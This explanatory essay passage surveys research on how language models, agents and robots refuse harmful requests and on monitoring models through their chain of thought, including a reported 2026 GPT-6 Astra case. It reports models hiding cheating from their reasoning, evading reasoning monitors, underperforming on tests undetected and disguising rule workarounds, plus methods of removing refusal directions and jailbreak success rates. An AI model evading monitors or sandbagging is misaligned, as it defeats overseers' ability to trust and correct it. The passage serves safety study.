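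The last change was also unusually easy to adapt to. It took several years, and researchers could try their methods on GPT-2, which was too weak to do much harm, before anything like ChatGPT existed. It also replaced agents that knew nothing about people with models trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so researchers could use their ordinary understanding of people to make sense of the new systems. That would be harder with most of the planned successors whose weights keep changing or that learn from sensors.

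Still, this history offers some guidance about which expertise might last. RLHF lasted because it required very little of the system it was applied to, while side-effect measures faded because they required much more. Specification gaming rose and fell with the amount of reward in training. A researcher who in 2022 kept only the ideas that had come from transformers would have discarded the boat-racing example of specification gaming and needed it again three years later.

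## Intuitions about refusals

Researchers have had more practice predicting refusals than almost anything else language models do. A refusal, in which a model declines a request that seems harmful, is also easy to recognise, so intuitions about refusals should pass Kahneman and Klein's test.

People who work with chatbots tend to think of refusal as a single switch that post-training installs. They expect the model to decide whether to refuse in the first few words of its reply. They also expect a limited set of training examples to be enough for many cases, because a model that has learned to refuse some harmful requests usually refuses similar ones. Research on transformers partly supports these expectations. Other researchers have since tested them on models without attention, on models that don't write from left to right, and on systems that click buttons or move robot arms.

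### A switch inside the model

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the switch in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. An activation is the list of numbers that stands for a token at a given layer, and one can picture it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each group. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

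*r* = (1/|*H*|) Σ *x*(*h*) − (1/|*S*|) Σ *x*(*s*)

Here *H* is the set of harmful instructions *h*, *S* is the set of harmless instructions *s*, and *x* is the activation at a chosen layer, just after the instruction ends. If each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones, *r* would be (2, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number. Each layer and position gives its own candidate for *r*, and the researchers kept the one that controlled refusals best on a separate set of prompts.

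Adding *r* to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B would not explain how yoga benefits the body, saying that yoga might be dangerous. Removing the component along *r* stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests and hardly changed their other abilities. The direction was therefore a cause of refusals, not just correlated with them.

Later work has made the switch look less simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found a different direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. But pushing a model along any of these directions had much the same effect, apparently because the different kinds of refusal share a core. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages,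 cites Wollschläger and colleagues, who found whole families of directions that can control refusal. It also cites Zhao and colleagues, who found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a model can register that a request is harmful and still answer it.

Thinking of refusal as a switch is still a useful simplification for chatbots. But the 2024 experiments used only transformers, so they could not show whether the switch depended on attention.

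### Refusals in models without attention

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tested this on several designs. Its main transformers were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It also tested Falcon-Mamba-7B, a pure state-space model; RWKV-6, which uses a different kind of recurrence; and Zamba2-7B, a hybrid.

Two networks trained separately arrange their internal numbers differently, so a direction copied straight from one to the other means nothing. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore ran the same prompts through both models and recorded the activations in pairs. They then looked for the matrix *R* that minimizes ‖*RX*ₛ − *X*ₜ‖ subject to *R*ᵀ*R* = *I*, where the columns of *X*ₛ hold the first model's activations and those of *X*ₜ hold the second's. Under this constraint, *R* can rotate or mirror the space but cannot stretch or bend it. This prevents *R* from building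 a refusal direction for the second model out of unrelated material, as a more flexible map might have done.

They then trained a detector for harmful prompts on Llama's activations and rotated it into Falcon-Mamba. They scored it by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector scored 1.00, even on pairs of prompts with matched wording. That test was easy, so they also held out whole categories of harm. On the hardest category, Falcon-Mamba's own detector fell to 0.78 and Llama's to 0.75. In the most informative control, they fitted the rotation on mismatched pairs, in which the two activations came from different prompts. Llama's detector then scored 0.33, worse than guessing. The rotation works only when it is fitted on matching prompts, which is good evidence that the two models arrange those prompts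 in the same way.

The direction taken from Llama also controlled Falcon-Mamba's behaviour. Falcon-Mamba normally gave unsafe answers to 10.5% of harmful prompts. Removing the Llama direction raised this to 44.0%, about the same as removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction (41.5%). Removing a random direction did not raise it (9.0%).

The place to read the direction didn't carry over. In all these designs, each layer computes a new output and adds it to a running total called the residual stream. Bosco and Srinivasan got a usable direction from the new output, before the addition, and the component that produces this output differs between architectures. When they estimated the direction from the running total instead and strengthened it by the same amount, Falcon-Mamba produced repetitive nonsense. A direction estimated from the new output worked equally well wherever they applied it in Falcon-Mamba.

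This is a little surprising, because Arditi and colleagues took their direction from the running total and it worked. Bosco and Srinivasan report that such a direction can work at low strengths, within a much narrower range. A researcher who used the older method on a new architecture might therefore conclude that the model has no refusal direction, when the problem is the method.

In one test, researchers strengthened the direction whenever a detector flagged a prompt as harmful. The table shows how often one common type of jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals, succeeded before and after this change.

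| Model | Type | Where they read the direction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | transformer | attention output | 98.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | transformer | attention output | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | state-space | block output | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| RWKV-6 | recurrent | time-mix output | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Zamba2-7B | hybrid | attention output | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Zamba2-7B | hybrid | state-space output | 31.7% | 5.0% |

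This defence works only as well as returning a fixed refusal whenever the detector fires. It is useful mainly as evidence that the same kind of direction controls refusals in all four designs.

The evidence is weaker for RWKV-6. A detector imported from Llama scored 1.00 there too. Removing the imported direction raised unsafe answers from 3.0% to 54.7%, but removing a random direction also raised them, to 32.3%, so much of the effect may come from removing any direction at all. In Zamba2, removing the direction had a large effect in the state-space layers and an inconclusive one in the attention layers, the part that most resembles a transformer. Each model exists in only one safety-trained version, so it is not yet known whether these results are typical of their designs.

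### Why different networks might agree

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect such agreement. A language model multiplies its last internal state *h* by a matrix *W* to get a score for every possible next token. Suppose a second model, with state *h*′ and matrix *W*′, gives the same scores for every input, so that *W*′*h*′ = *Wh*. If *W*′ has full rank, meaning that no two internal states give the same scores, then *h*′ is a fixed matrix times *h*. Lee and Kondor prove that, under standard conditions, this matrix is unique and invertible. If the models also add a constant to each score, the two states may also differ by a constant shift.

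The proof doesn't depend on how either model computes its state, so one could be a transformer and the other a state-space model, and a detector that works on one would have an exact counterpart on the other. Lee and Kondor also show that models which agree approximately have approximately matching states. In an experiment, they moved safety detectors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without labelled examples from Mistral, but both models are transformers.

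The theorem covers only the last layer, whereas Bosco and Srinivasan also worked with earlier ones. It also assumes that the models behave alike. This is probably the more important restriction, because it suggests that their similar behaviour is why they share a representation of refusal. All the models in Bosco and Srinivasan's comparison learned to predict human text, and their developers trained them to refuse mostly the same requests. The experiment therefore shows that refusals can survive the loss of attention, but not that they would survive in a system that learned from something else or does a different job.

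### The first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence that the first few tokens of a reply determine whether a model refuses. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 96.1% of the paper's harmful test prompts with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". That version had evidently learned from human text how a refusal continues, and lacked only the tendency to begin one.

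Qi and colleagues also compared how the trained and untrained versions would continue the same harmful answer, one token at a time. The two versions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. The researchers called this shallow safety alignment, and it helps explain why a little further training can undo a model's refusals.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why training would have this effect. During training on example refusals, the push on a token's score is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. If, before this training, the model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 as the first word of its reply to a harmful request, the push is 0.95. If it gives the next word of a refusal a probability of 0.9 after "I'm sorry, but I can't help with", the push is only 0.1. Most of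 the learning happens at the start because the model can already predict the rest. Real text is less predictable than this example. Lyu and colleagues found that the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens and stayed high without approaching certainty, so the model still learns something from later words.

Shallow refusals therefore result from ordinary training on left-to-right text, and developers can change them without abandoning the transformer. Qi and colleagues got deeper refusals by training on examples in which a response starts badly and then recovers. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harm in a model's activations became clearer as a harmful answer went on, though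 they showed up mainly when researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The expectation that every transformer settles refusals in its opening words may already be out of date.

### When the beginning is not written first

A left-to-right model writes the first words of a reply first, but a diffusion language model can start anywhere. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tracked refusals in two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. The words "sorry" and "can't" mostly appeared early in both the generation process and the reply, within the first 8% of steps and the first 2–8% of positions.

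To see which sense matters, they fixed a refusal sentence in place before the first step and varied its position in the reply. The version of LLaDA without safety training gave unsafe answers to 86.3% of harmful prompts. That rate fell to 7.7% with the sentence at the beginning and to 41.9% with it three-quarters of the way through. In Dream, the rate fell from 66.5% to 10.9% with the sentence at the beginning, but only to 60.4% with it three-quarters of the way through. When they instead fixed a single refusal word during generation, it had little effect on the models without safety training after about the eighth step. Both timing and position matter, a distinction that researchers used to transformers have never had to make.

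Wang and colleagues also found refusals that began while the models were writing but were missing from the finished answers. Signs of refusal appeared during the writing of 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, but the model kept a refusal word in only 4.1% of them. In safe answers the signs lasted about three times as long, and the model nearly always kept the word. Part of the problem was the order in which the model finalized its words, though someone who read only a finished unsafe answer might conclude that the model had never learned to refuse that kind of request. Without any retraining, Wang and colleagues reduced unsafe answers by making the models keep a refusal word that appeared early and persisted.

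Training can also account for the new order of writing. In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) blanked out random parts of harmful texts and trained diffusion models to fill each blank with the marker that ends a text. The models were therefore trained to stop at any position and stage of completion. Across five kinds of test, LLaDA's average rate of harmful answers fell from 60.2% to 6.8%, while ordinary refusal training reduced it only to 51.5%. On an attack designed for diffusion models, the rate fell from 82.9% to 1.3%. LLaDA's scores on general knowledge and mathematics dropped by less than a point, and the method caused no refusals on a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

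The intuition that refusals come early thus survived the move to diffusion models, but the training that researchers had based on it worked poorly there. Jeung and colleagues also changed the form of a refusal, so that their models stop without apologising or explaining.

### Familiar harm in an unfamiliar form

Research on the refusal direction gives some support to the expectation that refusals spread to similar requests. Arditi and colleagues computed the direction from 128 harmful prompts, and it controlled refusals of harmful prompts from a separate collection. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) took refusal directions from text alone and strengthened them in models that also accept images. At most layers, the models then refused unsafe images more often than safe ones.

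But they also refused many safe images, and at one layer of Gemma 3 they refused 96.4% of them. D'Incà and colleagues traced this to image activations, which lie towards the refusal side whatever the image shows. They corrected for this by averaging the activations for randomly coloured images, which have no content, and subtracting that average from every image's activation. The direction then separated safe images from unsafe ones much better, which showed that the models' distinction between safe and harmful content had carried over from text to images.

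Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, found a more serious failure. They invented a way of writing that keeps a text's meaning but looks unlike any ordinary language. Llama3-8B could not use it until they trained it to, with only harmless material. Its skills then carried over almost completely. It scored 67.0% on school mathematics problems in plain English and 64.3% in the new form, and did slightly better on a science test in the new form. Its refusals carried over much less. It gave harmful answers to 1.7% of harmful requests in plain English and 40.3% in the new form.

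The gap varied between models. In a related test, the rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0% for Gemini 3 Flash but only from zero to 12.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Other trained behaviour weakened too. Gemini sided with a user's mistaken opinion 52.0% of the time in plain text and 68.7% of the time in the new form. Li and colleagues used an artificial form of writing, and a natural one might give a smaller gap.

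Together with Bosco and Srinivasan's results, this suggests that refusals depend less on a model's architecture than on the forms of request it was trained to refuse. Models trained to refuse requests in ordinary text still refused them after their attention was replaced. But refusals partly failed in an unchanged transformer when requests came in a form that its refusal training had not covered. If a future system learns to handle a new kind of input after its safety training, researchers should expect it to be able to follow harmful requests in that form before it reliably refuses them.

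### Refusals in agents that use computers

Acting is also a new form, and language models already do it. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on the same harmful prompts, both as chatbots and as agents that could type commands into a computer. Only the standing instructions differed. As a chatbot, Claude 4 Sonnet refused 96% of the prompts and fulfilled 4%. As an agent, it fulfilled 21%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share fulfilled rose from 10% to 44%.

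On a separate set of 52 harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 90% and refused 2%. Low completion rates can be misleading, because an agent may try a task and fail rather than refuse it. Tian and colleagues checked this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with harmless versions of the same tasks. The model refused none of them, and its success rate rose from 59.6% to 82.7%, so at least some of its failures on the harmful versions were refusals.

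*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, found that four open models attempted every harmful task. In a test reported in *Fara-7B* (2025), one of the four, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, refused only 3.8% of harmful tasks, while the model Fara-7B, also small and built to operate computers, refused 94.2%. The contrast suggests that a model that operates a computer can still refuse, and that much depends on how developers train it.

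These tests state the harm in the request, as a chatbot user would. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) spreads the harm over several screens. For example, an agent has to book a spa session for a client. According to one page, the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and according to another, the session is in a hot tub at 40 °C. Neither page is alarming on its own, and the request is ordinary. The general-purpose open models and several Chinese companies' leading models made such bookings in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned first. When the user mentioned the danger in one sentence, the range was 1.1% to 22.0%.

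The agents opened the relevant pages in at least 99.3% of runs. When Zhou and colleagues asked about those pages, the agents said that the booking should not go ahead. Some wrote the conflict down in their reasoning and still confirmed the booking. The same warning stopped agents far more often when it appeared in the user's instructions than when it appeared on a screen. Chat training may be part of the reason, since the thing to refuse in a chat is usually the request itself.

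The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI did much better, making harmful bookings in at most 3.6% of runs. But three of the five configurations that Zhou and colleagues tested completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the safe versions of the tasks. In 93% of runs of the harmful versions, one version of GPT-6.1 Sol looped until it ran out of steps, which is hard to call a refusal even though the model caused almost no harm.

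### Refusals in robots

In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) put seven recent models in control of a simulated two-armed robot. The tasks included placing a can of compressed air on a burner and a lithium power bank in a pot of water. In text, the models refused 73% of requests for instructions. When they saw the scene through cameras and moved the robot's grippers, they refused 19%. Six of the models also controlled a real robot in the same way and refused 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot.

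The models might have failed to recognise the objects, so Sun and colleagues also gave them a list of what was on the table, but this didn't change the overall rate. When asked for a plan in text, with the same list, the models refused the burner task in 51 of 70 samples and the power bank task in 68 of 70, but they never refused either task when they controlled the robot.

Transcripts from the real robot point to several causes. Most often, a model misidentified an object and so never noticed the danger. In other cases, it named the object correctly but didn't work out what would happen. The models never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire in the 174 runs where they went ahead with the burner, though they raised these dangers in text. In a task that involved stabbing an object beside a loaf of bread, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes recognised the object as a doll and stabbed it anyway. Stabbing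 a doll does little harm, but the model had refused to do it in every text sample.

The drop was uneven. Both Claude models gave instructions for the doll task whenever a user asked in text, but across all models this task had the most refusals on the robot, often because the model treated the doll as possibly a real baby. Sun and colleagues used only one wording per task and few trials per combination, so the overall drop is more reliable than any single comparison.

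### Refusal without a conversation

All of these agents can still write, so they can say no, but many robot-control models can't. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and produces only movements. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) tested two such models on ordinary kitchen tasks with harmful reasons attached, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. One model, π0.5, completed 97.1% of the tasks when the reason was harmless and 95.4% to 96.6% when it was harmful, however openly the instruction stated the harm.

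The other model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed none of the tasks that came with a reason, whether harmful or harmless. Its training had never included instructions with an extra sentence, and any such sentence made it fail. A researcher who tested only harmful instructions would have mistaken this failure for a refusal.

Karne and Balaji also tested whether harmful instructions could be detected from the models' internal states. Both model families started as language models, then learned to handle images and finally to control robots. Before robot training, a simple detector separated harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly. After robot training, its scores for instructions that only implied the harm fell by 0.20 in one family and 0.27 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The information may still be there in a form that a simple detector cannot find. A detector that used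 only counts of the words in each instruction also scored between 0.97 and 1.00, so the earlier detectors may have relied partly on vocabulary.

Robot-control models can learn something like refusal. In *HazardArena* (2026), a robot arm trained on safe tasks completed the matching dangerous ones 39.6% of the time. Adding examples of refusal to the training reduced this to 0.4%, and the arm did the safe tasks as well as before. The safe-task result matters because an arm that had become clumsy would also have completed fewer dangerous tasks.

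For an agent that doesn't converse, then, refusal has to mean declining a harmful task because of the harm, while being willing to carry out a harmless task of equal difficulty. Researchers can test for this only with matched pairs of tasks, and they have to decide which alternatives count as refusals. Zhou and colleagues accept stopping, asking, or choosing a safe substitute. Testing would be harder with an agent that plans using a world model. It might compare ten plans, give the harmful one a low score and carry out another, and its behaviour would not show that it had refused anything. The harmful plan might have scored low because of the harm or because it was slow. If it was because the plan was slow, the agent might choose it as soon as it became quicker.

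Such an agent might also have no refusal direction for researchers to import. Bosco and Srinivasan's rotation needs the same prompts in both models, and an agent that reads no text has no prompts to match. Researchers could try matching images of the same scenes instead, since D'Incà and colleagues found that refusal directions carry over from text to images. But their models were built on language models that had already learned to refuse in text. Nobody has shown that an agent trained only on sensor data would represent harm in a comparable way, or at all.

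## Reading a model's reasoning

An agent that compares plans internally could drop a harmful one without anyone learning why. Current language models are easier to study because they usually write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers who see a model do something strange often start by reading its chain of thought, and they have learned from experience to expect a plain-language explanation of what the model did. Many are also reassured when they find nothing suspicious there, which is justified only if the model couldn't have done the worrying part of its thinking outside the chain of thought.

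### Why long reasoning has to be written down

A transformer makes one pass through its layers for each token it writes, and within that pass information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Layer 40 can use what layer 39 computed at the same position or an earlier one, but layer 5 can use layer 40's results only through the token itself, which the model reads as input on its next pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) concludes that any long enough series of steps must pass through the chain of thought, which serves as the model's working memory.

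Suppose a puzzle requires 500 calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before. A model can do many calculations side by side, but it has to do these in order. If it has 100 layers and each layer manages one calculation, it has to write down an intermediate result at least four times before it answers.

This argument shows that the text contains something the model uses, but not that people can understand it. A model could use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because they learned in pretraining to use words roughly as people do. The intuition therefore depends on both the upward flow of information and pretraining on human text, and a new design could remove either.

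The argument also covers only hard tasks. On easier ones, a model may write out its reasons but doesn't have to. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned it only about 25% of the time. Copying a hinted answer takes no long calculation, so the model didn't need to write the hint down.

Korbak and colleagues accept that some of the most serious harms may not require difficult reasoning. They think sabotage, or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, would probably require it, because both involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. But a model given enough access could do a lot of damage with one command.

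### How many steps a model can hide

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make the argument quantitative. They treat a model's computation as a network of simple operations, such as multiplying two numbers, and mark the points that people can read, which are normally the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one readable point to the next. A needlessly deep network can do the same computation, so the definition uses the shallowest network of reasonable size that gives the same results. Nobody can find that network for a real model, so researchers calculate an upper limit on the depth instead.

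Operations that run in parallel count only once toward depth. To add four numbers, a network can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results, for a depth of 2. Adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up. A layer that multiplies four inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum has a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a maximum depth of 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. This comes to 11,662 for the longest text the model accepts, and doubling the length of a text adds only 20.

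Designs are easier to compare if each layer counts as one step. The table does this for a model with 100 layers and a text of 1,000 positions.

| Design | Longest hidden path | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 100 layers, then a written token | 100 |
| Looped transformer, which runs 20 of its layers five times | 80 + (20 × 5) | 180 |
| Recurrent network, in which each layer passes a state to the next position | 100 up + 1,000 across | about 1,100 |
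| Latent reasoning, which feeds the top layer's output back into the bottom layer | 100 × 1,000 | about 100,000 |

A looped transformer reuses the same weights to perform more steps of computation, but it still has to produce a token at the end of each forward pass. A latent reasoner can keep reasoning without producing a token for as long as its developers allow.

State-space models seem to belong with the recurrent networks in the table, since they also carry a running summary from one position to the next. However, their summaries follow an unusually simple rule:

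*s*ₜ = *A*ₜ*s*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ

Here *s*ₜ is the summary after token *t*, and *A*ₜ and *b*ₜ don't depend on the previous summary. Two updates in a row give *s*₂ = *A*₂*A*₁*s*₀ + (*A*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂), which has the same form as a single update. A computer can therefore combine the updates in pairs, then combine the pairs, and cover 1,000 positions in about ten rounds. An ordinary recurrent network applies a more complicated function at each position, so it can't use this shortcut.

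Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, therefore counts Mamba, the best-known state-space design, as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. The linear-attention layers in some hybrids, such as the Chinese model Kimi K3, add somewhat more depth. Redwood is a little concerned about Kimi K3's depth, but would be more concerned if its developers had reached it by stacking more layers. So replacing attention, the change that "post-transformer" refers to, would leave most of the case for reading the chain of thought intact.

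Depth varies more among diffusion language models. In LLaDA and Dream, only a partly filled text is carried from one pass to the next, so the depth is that of a single pass. DiffusionGemma, a newer Google model, also carries over internal numbers, so its passes form one long hidden computation. A low depth doesn't guarantee a readable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a readable draft is a snapshot of a computation, whereas a chain of thought often sets out the reasoning in order.

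Memory could matter even more. If a model saved internal states from one conversation and used them in the next, each saved state could build on earlier ones, with no limit set by the model's size. Notes in ordinary text don't have this effect.

All these figures depend on what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard that anyone can apply before training begins. Roughly, a token counts as readable if it got its meaning from pretraining on human material and nobody has rebuilt the model to use it for something else. The measure therefore gives early warning of a change in architecture. Later reinforcement learning doesn't affect the score, so the measure can't detect when that training turns the reasoning into gibberish.

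The depth measure can also produce false alarms. Redwood found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored unusually high because it repeats a small balancing calculation 122 times per pass, at a depth of 100 each time. This adds 12,200 to the model's depth, but each calculation handles only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so the model could hardly use it to hide a plan.

### What a monitor can learn from the text

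Developers usually have a second model, called a monitor, read the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a monitor caught 95% of a certain kind of cheating on coding tasks when it could read the chain of thought, and 60% when it saw only what the model did. When they penalized the model for thinking about cheating, it kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it in the chain of thought.

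Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, built a broader set of tests. In some, they changed something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and asked the monitor whether the change had influenced the answer. In others, they asked which steps the model had used to solve a problem, or whether its output had a particular property, such as a hidden shortcut. The score is the share of real cases the monitor flags times the share of other cases it leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags 80% of the real cases and leaves 90% of the others unflagged scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

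Guan and colleagues found that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer chains of thought usually revealed more. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concluded that reading a model's reasoning can work far better than watching only its actions and outputs, but warned that changes in training, data or scale might make the reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI still described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor" in a later article about whether models can control what they write in it.

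### GPT-6 Astra

The technology news site *The Information* reported on 1 September 2026 that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth", another name for looping, in its new model Astra. Hashim (2026) notes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the claim came from one anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that, if true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". People were already worried about monitoring because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

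Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", its 2023 model. By Hashim's account, Pachocki didn't deny that Astra used recurrence, and OpenAI pointed to the same reply when asked for more detail. The claim that Astra uses recurrent depth therefore rests on an anonymous source and the lack of a denial.

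If the figure is right, Astra has far less depth than the 100,000-step reasoner in the table. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*, presented the story as one about neuralese, but a model with a depth so close to GPT-4's would still have to write down most long reasoning. The increase over Astra's immediate predecessors could still be larger than Pachocki's comparison suggests, because those models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, according to Redwood. For example, if GPT-4 had a depth of 120 steps and the previous model 80, Astra could have a depth of 240, three times its predecessor's, and still fit Pachocki's description.

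That would be a large jump by past standards. Redwood estimates that depth grows with roughly the eighth root of the computing power used in training. If computing power rises fivefold each year, depth grows about 22% a year (5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22) and doubles in three to four years. Some critics objected more to the precedent than to the size of the step, because they thought no company should give up any ability to monitor its models in exchange for performance.

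OpenAI released Astra two days after the report, and its own tests confirmed that the model was harder to monitor. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's chain of thought revealed less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. This was mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing at all. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, most of the difference disappeared.

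In a few tests the gap remained. When a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answer to a health question, its reasoning tended to give a justification that looked independent of that opinion. When Astra got around a rule on coding tasks, it often described the workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol was more open about bypassing the rule. OpenAI didn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment. A monitor given only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them.

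Astra was also much better at controlling its chain of thought. OpenAI gave models problems and told them how to reason, for example by avoiding certain words. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, Astra had to identify an official from a nickname without thinking about the question. In its chain of thought, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, then gave the right answer.

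The official might have been easy to recall, but the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra could also solve fairly hard problems without writing anything first. The institute rated competition mathematics problems by how long they take a person to solve. In a single pass, Sol answered half correctly at a difficulty of 3.6 minutes, and Astra at 30.9 minutes. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

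*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside analysis, could not locate Astra's limit because its tasks were too easy. Astra got at least 98% on ten of the sets of short-answer tasks. The analysis therefore added ten imaginary sets, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, but the need for it suggests that Astra can do a lot without writing out its reasoning.

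OpenAI also tested whether Astra could hide reasoning it did need to write. The model had to solve a mathematics problem in secret while working on a programming task, and OpenAI chose problems that Astra couldn't solve without a chain of thought. A monitor with access to both the model's reasoning and its actions detected the secret work every time. This result is what we would expect from Korbak and colleagues' argument, and it suggests that the argument still holds for Astra on sufficiently hard tasks.

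The results were worse for tasks that need little reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the model sometimes evaded monitors that read only its reasoning, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which the company asked for evasion, and says Astra is otherwise less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

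OpenAI said it was "quite confident" that architecture didn't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and "fairly confident" that it hadn't significantly rewarded or penalized the model for the content of its reasoning. The control had increased during reinforcement learning and was associated with the ability to answer without writing out its reasoning. But OpenAI's statement about architecture didn't address whether looping had also helped Astra do more in a single pass, as one would expect. Redwood considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant cause of the drop in monitorability.

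OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that models that predicted text more accurately after pretraining reasoned better without a chain of thought, and that some architectural changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their chains of thought. OpenAI called both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expected models to become harder to monitor as they became more intelligent.

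So architecture can matter, but it probably doesn't fully explain the change in Astra. The length of problem it could solve in one pass rose more than eightfold, while Redwood estimates that its depth rose threefold at most. This comparison is only weak evidence, because the two needn't rise in proportion and the eightfold figure may be inflated. If ordinary progress accounts for much of the change, researchers could become unable to learn much from a chain of thought even if models remain transformers.

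The decline doesn't seem to have reversed. In *An Alien Mind*, published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that OpenAI could rely less and less on monitoring chains of thought. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports from it that the updated Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

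### A proposal to disclose depth

Outsiders had to judge Astra's architecture from a leak and a social media post. A week after the release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommended that companies regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models. The reports would cover all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier, including research prototypes that never leave the company.

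Companies would not have to reveal their designs, because they could state a model's depth as a multiple of a public model's depth. Pachocki made a similar comparison with GPT-4, which nobody outside OpenAI can examine. An outside body would check the figure, perhaps by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims. Redwood also wants companies to publish evidence about how monitorable their models are, let outside experts run their own tests, and state in advance how they would weigh performance against monitorability.

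Disclosure was not a new idea to either side of the argument over Astra. Korbak and colleagues had recommended in 2025 that developers publish monitorability results and record any decision to adopt an architecture with less readable reasoning. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki and Greenblatt were both co-authors of that recommendation.

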